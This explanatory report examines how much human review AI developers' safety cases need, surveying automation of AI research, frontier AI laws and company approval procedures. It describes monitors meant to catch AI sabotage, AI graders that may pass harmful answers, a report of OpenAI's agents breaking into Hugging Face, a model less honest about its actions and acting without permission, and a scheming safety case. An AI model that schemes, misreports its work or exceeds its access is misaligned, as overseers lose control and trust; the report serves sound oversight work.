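# How Much Human Review an AI Developer's Safety Case Needs

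## What a safety case is and what "human-verified" could mean

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear operators, railways and oil companies have relied on safety cases for decades, and since 2024 developers of advanced AI models have begun to adopt them. A case is worth little unless someone competent reads it and looks for flaws. AI systems now do much of the work behind AI developers' safety cases, so regulators, auditors and developers have to decide how much of this review people must do before a case counts as human-verified. A case is human-verified when human involvement in it meets whatever standard is in force.

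*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a much-cited definition of a safety case from the UK's Defence Standard 00-56. Under this definition, the argument has to show that the system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". This restriction matters for AI because a case for a chat assistant with its filters on does not cover the same model running unattended on a company's servers.

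### The parts of a case

A full case can run to hundreds of pages, but its parts fit into five lines. Take an imaginary model, M, that a developer wants to release to the public:

1. Main claim: With its filters on, M is safe enough to offer to the public as a chat assistant.
2. Argument: The gravest danger in this use is that M helps an untrained person make a biological weapon, and M is safe enough if it almost never gives such help.
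3. Evidence: Testers tried 4,000 times to get such help, and M gave a usable answer twice.
4. Evidence: The testers used every method of attack that had worked against the developer's earlier models.
5. Defeater: A language model graded the 4,000 answers, and it may have passed usable answers as harmless.

Lines 1 to 4 are items, meaning claims, argument steps or pieces of evidence that someone can review separately. An item is critical if its failure would leave the main claim unsupported. Every item here is critical because a case this small has no redundancy. Longer cases have some, so if one of several separate tests of the same point turns out to be faulty, the others may still support it. Line 5 is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt an item. The developer could answer it by asking biologists to regrade a few hundred of the answers, or could leave it unanswered and claim less.

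Line 2 is the easiest to leave out. A test result of two usable answers in 4,000 bears on safety only once someone explains why that rate is low enough and why this danger is the one to worry about. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find this gap in a published framework for AI safety cases, where the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. Even a careful recheck of the numbers in such a case would not show whether they support the claim.

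A more realistic example comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, which has published sketches of safety cases for models more capable than those it had at the time. In one sketch, the main claim is that the model cannot sabotage the company's work or undermine its oversight without setting off monitors that read patterns in the model's internal activity. This claim rests on the subclaim that the researchers' method of finding those patterns is good enough to catch dangerous reasoning with high probability. The evidence for the subclaim is a set of hypothetical experiments on three models built to misbehave, in which the monitors fire every time a model misbehaves. An obvious defeater is that a model that went wrong by accident might not resemble the three that researchers made go wrong on purpose. Anthropic thought none of its sketches fully succeeded. It wrote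 that a case should be "a clear and checkable argument", which raises the question of who does the checking.

### From Windscale to AI developers

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. Habli and colleagues describe the change as part of a move away from regulation by compliance, in which the regulator prescribes the means. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator chooses the means and argues that they suffice. The reasoning was that operators know their own plant best and that prescriptive rules fall behind in fast-changing industries. Other sectors followed after their own disasters: the railways after the 1987 King's Cross fire and the 1988 Clapham derailment, offshore oil and gas after the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion, and high-rise housing after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people.

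Safety cases have a mixed record. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, and the review that followed drew attention to how a safety case can decay into paperwork that does little for safety. Specialists call this "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues describe it as a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the argument. The checking can be equally empty. A nominal review is one that somebody records as done but that could not have found serious errors, or did not look for them. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopted them because they looked sensible, and that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking. An AI regulator who borrows the method therefore cannot assume that it comes with a proven way of reviewing safety cases.

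AI developers came to safety cases late. Feakins and colleagues trace the current work to two early proposals, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written them into their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have adopted only part of the practice. In the older industries, a case starts with the design and lasts until decommissioning, whereas in most AI work it is a justification the developer prepares shortly before deploying a model. A reviewer who first sees the case at launch can check the test results, but it is too late to question how the developer trained the model.

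### Where AI systems enter the work

The evidence in an AI safety case comes largely from software. Producing it involves writing the code that runs the tests, grading the answers, and reading transcripts (step-by-step records of what a model did) for signs of trouble. The case is then drafted and the draft checked. AI systems can now take part in each of these steps.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much of a developer's code AI writes. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The count covers lines that reached production and that the company could attribute to Claude, across the whole codebase rather than just evaluation code. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the code in September 2026, according to the company's filing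 for a stock-market listing, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The two figures do not establish a trend, because the filing does not define a "contribution", as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, and Anthropic's leaders had already put the share at 90% or more when they counted scripts and experimental code.

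Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, presented in September, includes an index of AI involvement in research as a whole. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5.

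All of these figures are self-reported. Anthropic derived the index from its own Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and the company warns in its filing that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, provides some outside evidence on the general direction, having spent eleven weeks investigating research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's findings that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year before, that most of the speed-up came from AI, and that human researchers remained in control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found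 most informative, so outsiders can retrace only part of the reasoning.

AI models now do some of the grading as well. When Anthropic measured how often Claude succeeded at coding tasks, a Claude model judged what counted as success. In another test, the company took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked various Claude models for a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the human's. To check this judge for bias, the company repeated the test on 127 moments at which the human's move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. That is a reasonable check, and it shows that an AI grader can be tested, but it is not the same as a person rereading the verdicts.

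The gap between automated and human review is widest in the reading of transcripts. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 of their transcripts a week. The flagged transcripts went through further automated review, and about 50 a week, or one in 2,000, reached a person, Mint reports. These transcripts record everyday work, not safety tests, but a developer arguing that its agents behave well would rely on this kind of monitoring.

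There are fewer figures on drafting. A model that has run the tests can easily write the paragraphs that report them, and Anthropic's sketches list misleading summaries of experimental results as one way an AI could sabotage the organisation that uses it. AI also checks work at Anthropic, where an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change before it can be merged. After reviewing past incidents on claude.ai, the company estimates that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them, which skilled engineers had missed.

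AI checking does more than save money on human review, because people cannot keep up with the volume of AI output. Anthropic calls human code review a new bottleneck, and *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) finds that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Requiring people to read all of it would take a great deal of their time, whereas requiring only that they be "involved" would take almost none.

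### Four things a review requirement might demand

"Human-verified" sounds like one property. A rule that uses the phrase could be asking for any of four.

"Human-verified" could mean that a person wrote the case. This is attractive because people who write an argument themselves usually have to understand it. But a strict version of the requirement would rule out most of what a company like Anthropic now produces, and a looser version is hard to define. If an engineer types a high-level prompt, supervises for an afternoon and accepts the result, it is not obvious who the author is.

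"Human-verified" could mean that a person checked the case, regardless of who or what wrote it. Whether a case qualifies would then depend on which items the reviewer looked at, what they compared them with, and whether they could have found a serious error if there had been one.

The purpose of the rule might instead be independence, meaning the reviewer's separation from the author in person, management line, organisation or financial interest. Independence comes in degrees, so a colleague from the next team has a little and an outside body that the developer does not pay has much more. It also guards against a different failure than checking does, because a skilled reviewer may find an error and have strong reasons not to report it.

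Finally, "human-verified" could mean that a named person approved the case and answers for it. The regulator can then hold that person responsible, which should make them careful, though whether it does depends on the consequences they would face. Approval alone also doesn't require the person to know anything about the case.

Suppose a language model wrote the test code for M, graded the 4,000 answers and drafted the safety case. The manager who ran the project reads a one-page summary, finds it sensible and signs. The case now has an approver who answers for it, but no person wrote or checked it. It also lacks independence, because the only person involved was in charge of the work and wanted it finished. If the only rule is that "a human must verify the safety case", the manager can claim in good faith to have complied.

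The opposite combination also exists. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, which serves much the same purpose as a safety case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is some evidence that the outside review was more than nominal. But METR neither wrote nor approved the section. Anthropic is responsible for the report, which it published before the review appeared.

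### Bright lines, graduated tests, and what to want from them

Once a rule-maker has chosen which of the four to demand, they must also decide how to tell whether a developer has met the demand. A bright-line test is one that the rule-maker sets in advance and that a developer passes or fails on one observable fact. Two examples are "a named officer has signed the case" and "people have regraded at least 10% of the answers".

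In a graduated test, the review required, or the credit given for it, varies by degree. A tiered test does this by setting a fixed amount or independence of review for each level of risk. For example, it might require a colleague's check for a model that can do little harm and an outside organisation's check for one that might help with biological weapons. In a case-by-case test, someone decides afterwards whether the review was adequate by weighing several factors, such as the reviewer's skill, time and access, rather than by applying a fixed schedule.

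British regulators faced a similar choice in the 1960s between prescribing means and setting goals. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to harden safety-case arguments into fixed standards because, they argue, the whole method depends on flexibility. But their objection concerns what goes into the case. A regulator could let the developer argue for safety in any way it likes and still set clear, fixed rules for the review.

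Two things that one would want from any such test are predictability and fairness. A test is predictable if developers can know in advance whether they comply. Fairness has a narrow sense in this context: the test should not fail sound review, and it should not pass empty review. (Whether small developers can afford the review is a separate question.)

Suppose one developer's engineers spend two weeks regrading M's answers by hand, find eleven that the grader wrongly passed, and correct the safety case, but the officer who should sign it falls ill and the model is released without a signature. At a second developer, the officer signs without opening the file. Under a signature test, the first developer fails and the second passes. Both results are wrong, though either developer could have predicted them. A sensible judge who looked into the facts would probably reverse both. But a third developer,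 whose staff regraded 300 of the 4,000 answers and found no errors, couldn't know whether 300 was enough until the judge ruled. A tiered test could set the number in advance, provided everyone agrees on which tier M belongs in.

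## What frontier AI laws, codes and proposals ask of reviewers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and the European Union and three American states now have rules for the companies that build them. These rules mostly require documents that serve part of the purpose of a safety case, such as safety frameworks and model reports. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. A model report, called a "transparency report" in some laws, describes the risks the developer found in one model and what the developer did about them.

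A reviewer can read the developer's framework for the imaginary model M and judge whether the policy is sensible. But a developer with an excellent policy can still misgrade the 4,000 answers, and to catch that, the reviewer needs the report on M and the test results behind it.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the few providers whose general-purpose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that gives these providers one way to show that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must meet the duties whether or not they sign. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

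The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (drafting led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides for two kinds of outside scrutiny. One relies on a Model Report, which a signatory must give to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before placing a model on the market. According to the law firm BCLP, the report has to cover how the company identified, analysed and mitigated systemic risks. A thorough report would come close to a safety case, but the developer can launch the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report.

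The other kind of scrutiny is testing by independent external evaluators, which Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied with the Code, or if it cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. Similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. If M scores about the same as its predecessor, which outsiders tested last year, its developer might qualify for the first exemption, even though similar scores are little evidence that M's new filters hold. The second exemption is understandable in a young field with few evaluators, but it weakens the requirement most when outside reviewers are hardest to find.

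Even where no exemption applies, evaluators may test a model without reviewing the developer's argument. In M's safety case, they would produce new evidence alongside line 3, the 4,000 attempts. Line 2, which explains why a very low rate of dangerous answers makes M safe enough, could go to the AI Office without any outsider having questioned it.

### California, New York and Illinois

American laws began by requiring disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework, and to report critical incidents. They must also disclose how much third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but they can comply by disclosing that none did.

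*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, but gives government bodies powers to check their claims. This arrangement depends on having people who can do the checking, and the paper concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

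Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 are meant to help with that. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Under SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organizations" for their expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to the official digest, reproduced on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating them. Each organisation must then report annually to the agency and the legislature.

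SB 813 changed considerably in the legislature, mostly in what a developer would gain from review. An early draft let private bodies certify models. If someone later sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant showed otherwise. That presumption would have made certification valuable to developers and given them a reason to prefer lenient reviewers. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a later draft had the commission write two sets of standards, a minimum set for compliance with California law and an advanced set for systems that substantially exceeded it. The digest of the enacted law mentions neither the presumption nor the two sets. A California State Senate press release from the bill's author, Jerry McNerney, calls the result a voluntary framework. Developers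 will therefore have a list of recognised outside reviewers to choose from, but SB 813 does not require them to use one.

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register with the state by 1 January 2027. From then on they must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state has also set up its own testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists. These reviewers should be independent of the developers, since the state provides the staff and the computing power. However, they can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. A reviewer in Binghamton could attack M once it was on sale, but could not read the 4,000 graded answers unless the developer chose to publish them.

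Illinois is the first state to require outside review. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, became law on 6 July 2026 and takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the Act closely follows the California and New York laws and adds the audit to them. As in those states, developers must publish a framework and, before deploying a new or substantially modified model, issue a transparency report (bill summary, LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Each must hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).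 The audits begin in 2028, says Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

The Illinois audit checks compliance, so it compares what the developer did with what the law and the developer's own framework require. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the audit as a step from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended. That is a real advance on publishing a policy. But if M's developer had promised in its framework that a language model would grade the test answers, an auditor could confirm that the model graded all 4,000 and find nothing wrong. The auditor might check whether the grades were right only if the audit's terms required it.

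After Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and others raised concerns, lawmakers amended the bill before passing it to clarify who may act as auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect trade secrets. Local radio station Rewind 93.5 reported these changes, along with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

### Voluntary accords and a planned standards body

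Federal policy has mostly relied on voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On paper, this resembles a listed company's audit arrangements, but no one can enforce it in court. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the accord but argued that one company going back on its commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

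The Paris call for AI safety and security, an international declaration, has similar limits. Canada and five other governments have signed it, along with ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies agreed to allow "some" independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

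The largest developers also want a standing standards body. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By the end of the month, the plan was to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and model it on the American financial regulator FINRA, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). FINRA is a private non-profit funded by the firms it regulates. It writes and enforces rules for Wall Street and licenses the people who work there. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed FINRA as a template in July.

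FINRA is a helpful comparison up to a point, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Stan writes that the AI companies first wanted federal oversight and now reportedly plan an authority of their own. If no public agency oversees that authority, the companies under review would both pay for the reviewer and decide what counts as a pass. The authority's independence would then depend heavily on who sat on its board and who could dismiss them.

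### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

Anthropic has proposed two versions of a federal law within about six weeks. The first is a confidential draft bill that the company showed to members of Congress. Politico obtained it, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a company and its frontier models. The company could pay them, provided the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". Evaluators who found a listed type of imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

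Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, gives both figures. The thresholds are exact, but an evaluator would have to estimate future casualties, and two competent evaluators could easily reach estimates on opposite sides of 50.

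*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, presents the second version, this time as a set of principles. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Review would then happen earlier, while it could still affect the training. Evaluators with access like an employee's would work inside each company, as supervisors do in banks.

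The essay differs from the draft bill in what it would leave to the states and the courts. Politico described the draft as overriding some state AI laws. Under the essay's proposal, federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Amodei as opposing broad preemption. Companies that met the new requirements would still be liable for harm under ordinary tort law, InfoCom reports. Passing a review would therefore not protect a developer in the way the early draft of SB 813 would have.

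Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors. He argues that the delay would give researchers more time for safety tests, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. A fixed wait comes closer than most of these ideas to setting an amount of review, but it guarantees only that reviewers have time. A developer could let the whole period pass without anyone reading the safety case.

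OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Each demonstration would in effect be a safety case, and the threshold would set its deadline.

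The proposal is much vaguer about who would judge the demonstration. OpenAI leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI would also define the thresholds that trigger a review partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The company has published its own models' scores, but outsiders cannot verify them because it computed them with internal code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. A developer that measured its own perplexity could therefore influence when its review fell due.

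Other governments and standards bodies are at an earlier stage. Australia announced in November that it would legislate to make frontier companies allow independent evaluation of their models, with a new regulator to enforce this. The definitions, thresholds and penalties had not yet been settled, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats outside review as a market that may need government help to reach high quality. In the United States, ANSI invited volunteers in June to begin writing a consensus standard (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

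### The instruments compared

| Instrument and status | What gets reviewed | Reviewer and independence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter: voluntary route to duties enforceable since August 2026 | A report on each model, due before launch, and the model itself through testing | AI Office receives the report; independent external evaluators test the model, with two exemptions | Fines under the AI Act |
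| California SB 53: in force since January 2026 | A published framework and reports on new models | Developer makes the assessment and discloses any third-party role; government bodies can check claims | Civil penalties |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405: signed September 2026 | AI systems and models put forward for assessment | Organisations the state designates, and auditors on a state registry | SB 813 is voluntary, so a developer can go without |
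| New York RAISE Act: duties from January 2027 | A published framework and transparency reports | Developer makes the assessment; a separate state programme tests models using public information | Civil penalties |
| Illinois SB 315: audits from 2028 | Compliance, once a year | Independent third party that the developer retains | Up to $3 million per violation |
| White House Accord: signed September 2026 | Companies' internal controls | External auditor and a board committee | No legal force |
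| Standards Authority for Frontier AI: planned | Still to be settled | Industry body on the model of FINRA | Still to be settled |
| Anthropic's draft bill: October 2026 | A company and its frontier models, periodically | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the company may pay | 72-hour report of imminent risks; government may block a model above the harm thresholds |
| Amodei's principles: November 2026 | Models in four areas of risk, including during training and internal use | Agencies or licensed third parties, plus evaluators inside the company | Regulator may block training, release or internal use |
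| OpenAI's proposal: November 2026 | A demonstration of sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold | Left open | Left open |

### What the wording leaves undecided

Nearly all of these instruments use the word "independent", but they apply it to very different relationships. New York's scientists work for a public programme. In Illinois the developer retains the auditor, and under Anthropic's draft bill the developer could also pay the evaluator. Barring payment that depends on the result prevents developers from paying for a pass, but evaluators still face pressure because those who report bad news may not get next year's contract. Regulators could reduce that pressure by choosing the evaluator or fixing the length of the contract in advance.

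A developer can also support a reviewer financially in ways that a rule about fees would miss. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR, an independent evaluator, investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article reposted by the California State Senate, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free. An investigator that needs this much help from the company it is investigating depends on that company's goodwill, whether or not anyone pays a fee, though nothing here suggests that METR went easy on OpenAI.

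Reviewers' career moves are even harder to regulate. Ziosi and colleagues disclose where contributors to their report on California's law have gone since working on it. One writer is now at Anthropic, an adviser is at OpenAI, and another writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Such moves are normal in a small field, and disclosing them is good practice, but a check of financial interests on the day of an audit would reveal little about a reviewer's next employer.

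The word "qualified" raises a different problem, because people are qualified only in particular subjects. A registry or a licence lets a developer know in advance whether its reviewer will count. But an auditor who is expert in corporate compliance could follow M's whole test procedure and still not recognise a usable step towards a biological weapon in an answer that the grader had marked harmless. SB 813 at least ties designation to expertise in assessing AI risks. For a safety case like M's, a drafter would probably want to go further and match the reviewer's skills to each critical item, so that a biologist regrades the answers and a statistician examines the sample.

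"Adequate" and similar words are the vaguest of the three. OpenAI asks for "sufficient" safeguards, Amodei would block "unacceptable" risks, and the early draft of SB 813 referred to "acceptable" mitigation. These words describe the safety of the model, so a rule-maker could define every one of them precisely without specifying how thoroughly the reviewer must check. OpenAI admits, in a passage quoted by Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". Whoever exercises that judgment will be applying a case-by-case test, even if the rules look fixed.

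A requirement for an independent reviewer also doesn't settle whether a person reads the evidence. An outside firm could have an AI system go through the evidence, sign the result, and still be independent. This is a practical matter, because METR's investigation used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. That model may have been the best tool for the job, given the volume of material, but related models may share blind spots. If an auditor gave M's 4,000 answers to a model closely related to the one that first graded them, agreement between the two would be weak evidence that the grades were right. Legislators who want people to check particular items therefore need to name those items and say that people must check them.

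When lawyers and officials summarise these instruments, they pick out who reviews, how often and what follows. None of these determines how many answers M's developer must have a person regrade. A figure could still appear in the detail of a statute, in the appendices to the EU Code or in the procedures and criteria that California has yet to write, so a drafter should read the operative text before assuming that there is none. Legislators can be exact about human checking. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires at least two people to confirm certain biometric identifications separately, though that rule does not apply to a frontier developer's safety case.

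## How developers approve safety cases and what outside reviewers have done

A developer's own employees are usually the first people who can reject its safety case. Outside reviewers tend to come later, with less access and less power to stop anything. OpenAI has published a good deal about its internal approvals since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so its procedure is easy to follow from start to finish.

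### OpenAI's procedure

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for succeeding. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star", but it admits that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

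The guidelines don't cover using a model inside the company or releasing it to the public, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They therefore wouldn't cover the safety case for the imaginary model M, which concerns a public release.

The documentation has to explain how the developer will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it. OpenAI wants both people and AI agents to check the training datasets. The guidelines also call for dissents, or "pre-mortems", according to an outline by thezvi. In a pre-mortem, people assume that a project has failed and explain what went wrong.

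OpenAI has good reason to want dissents recorded. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time, according to a New York Times article that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. A dissent shown to every approver is harder to ignore than an email, but an approver with a release date to meet can still overrule it.

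The documentation then goes to several senior managers, each of whom should be able to veto the run. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, lists a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run are also accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this accountability to count in their performance reviews.

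Three vetoes are stricter than one signature because a single doubtful approver can stop the run, though they don't ensure that anyone reads the documentation. All three approvers also work for OpenAI, and the research lead or vice-president may be approving a run that they are responsible for delivering. thezvi would give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well, so that they aren't all held at one level of management. In July the interim head of safety systems worked under a vice-president who also led alignment, according to Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left*. A head of safety's veto is a weaker check if they have to use it against a run that their own manager has approved.

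Some checks continue after approval. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI gives staff 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert is a false alarm, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This bright-line rule for human review applies to alerts, not to the safety case itself.

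In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a procedure that goes beyond training. A model moves through three stages: research in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), internal deployment (where employees use it for practical work), and external deployment. It needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure that the model is well behaved. Once the model has wider access, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Someone who approved the model at the first stage has therefore checked rather little of what safety at the third stage depends on.

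By November OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced, seven weeks after describing them more as an aspiration. It was less definite about who reviews its decisions. It wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, and overseen by a board committee. This wording does not require the group to review anything. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* was firmer. Under it, the group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board committee oversees the result.

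Some evidence suggests that internal review at OpenAI can stop a model's release. In September the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission. But the news broke on the day OpenAI published its guidelines, so the cancellation is hardly a test of the three vetoes. According to thezvi, Sam Altman also described the decision as a fairly ordinary one about a model that would not have been good for users.

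### Approval at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of the first such policies and found that the developers said only that they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards.

By 2025, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had named the bodies that would make approval decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes DeepMind's rule that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve a response plan once a model reached an alert threshold. DeepMind gave three internal councils as examples. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sent high-risk cases to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. In the policy, Anthropic also promised an "affirmative case" that would identify the main risks from models pursuing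 the wrong goals and explain how the company had reduced them. Anthropic has since begun to publish risk reports.

OpenAI's guidelines call for documentation of every frontier reinforcement learning run, whereas DeepMind's 2025 rule required its councils to approve a plan only after a test showed that a model had reached a threshold. If a faulty test scored a model below a threshold it had in fact reached, the councils would have had no plan to approve and less chance to catch the error. A drafter who ties human review to a threshold should therefore have someone check the results just below it.

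### The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case

DeepMind has also published a safety case in enough detail for outsiders to take it apart. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and it argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm in this way. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument, which in outline runs:

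1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

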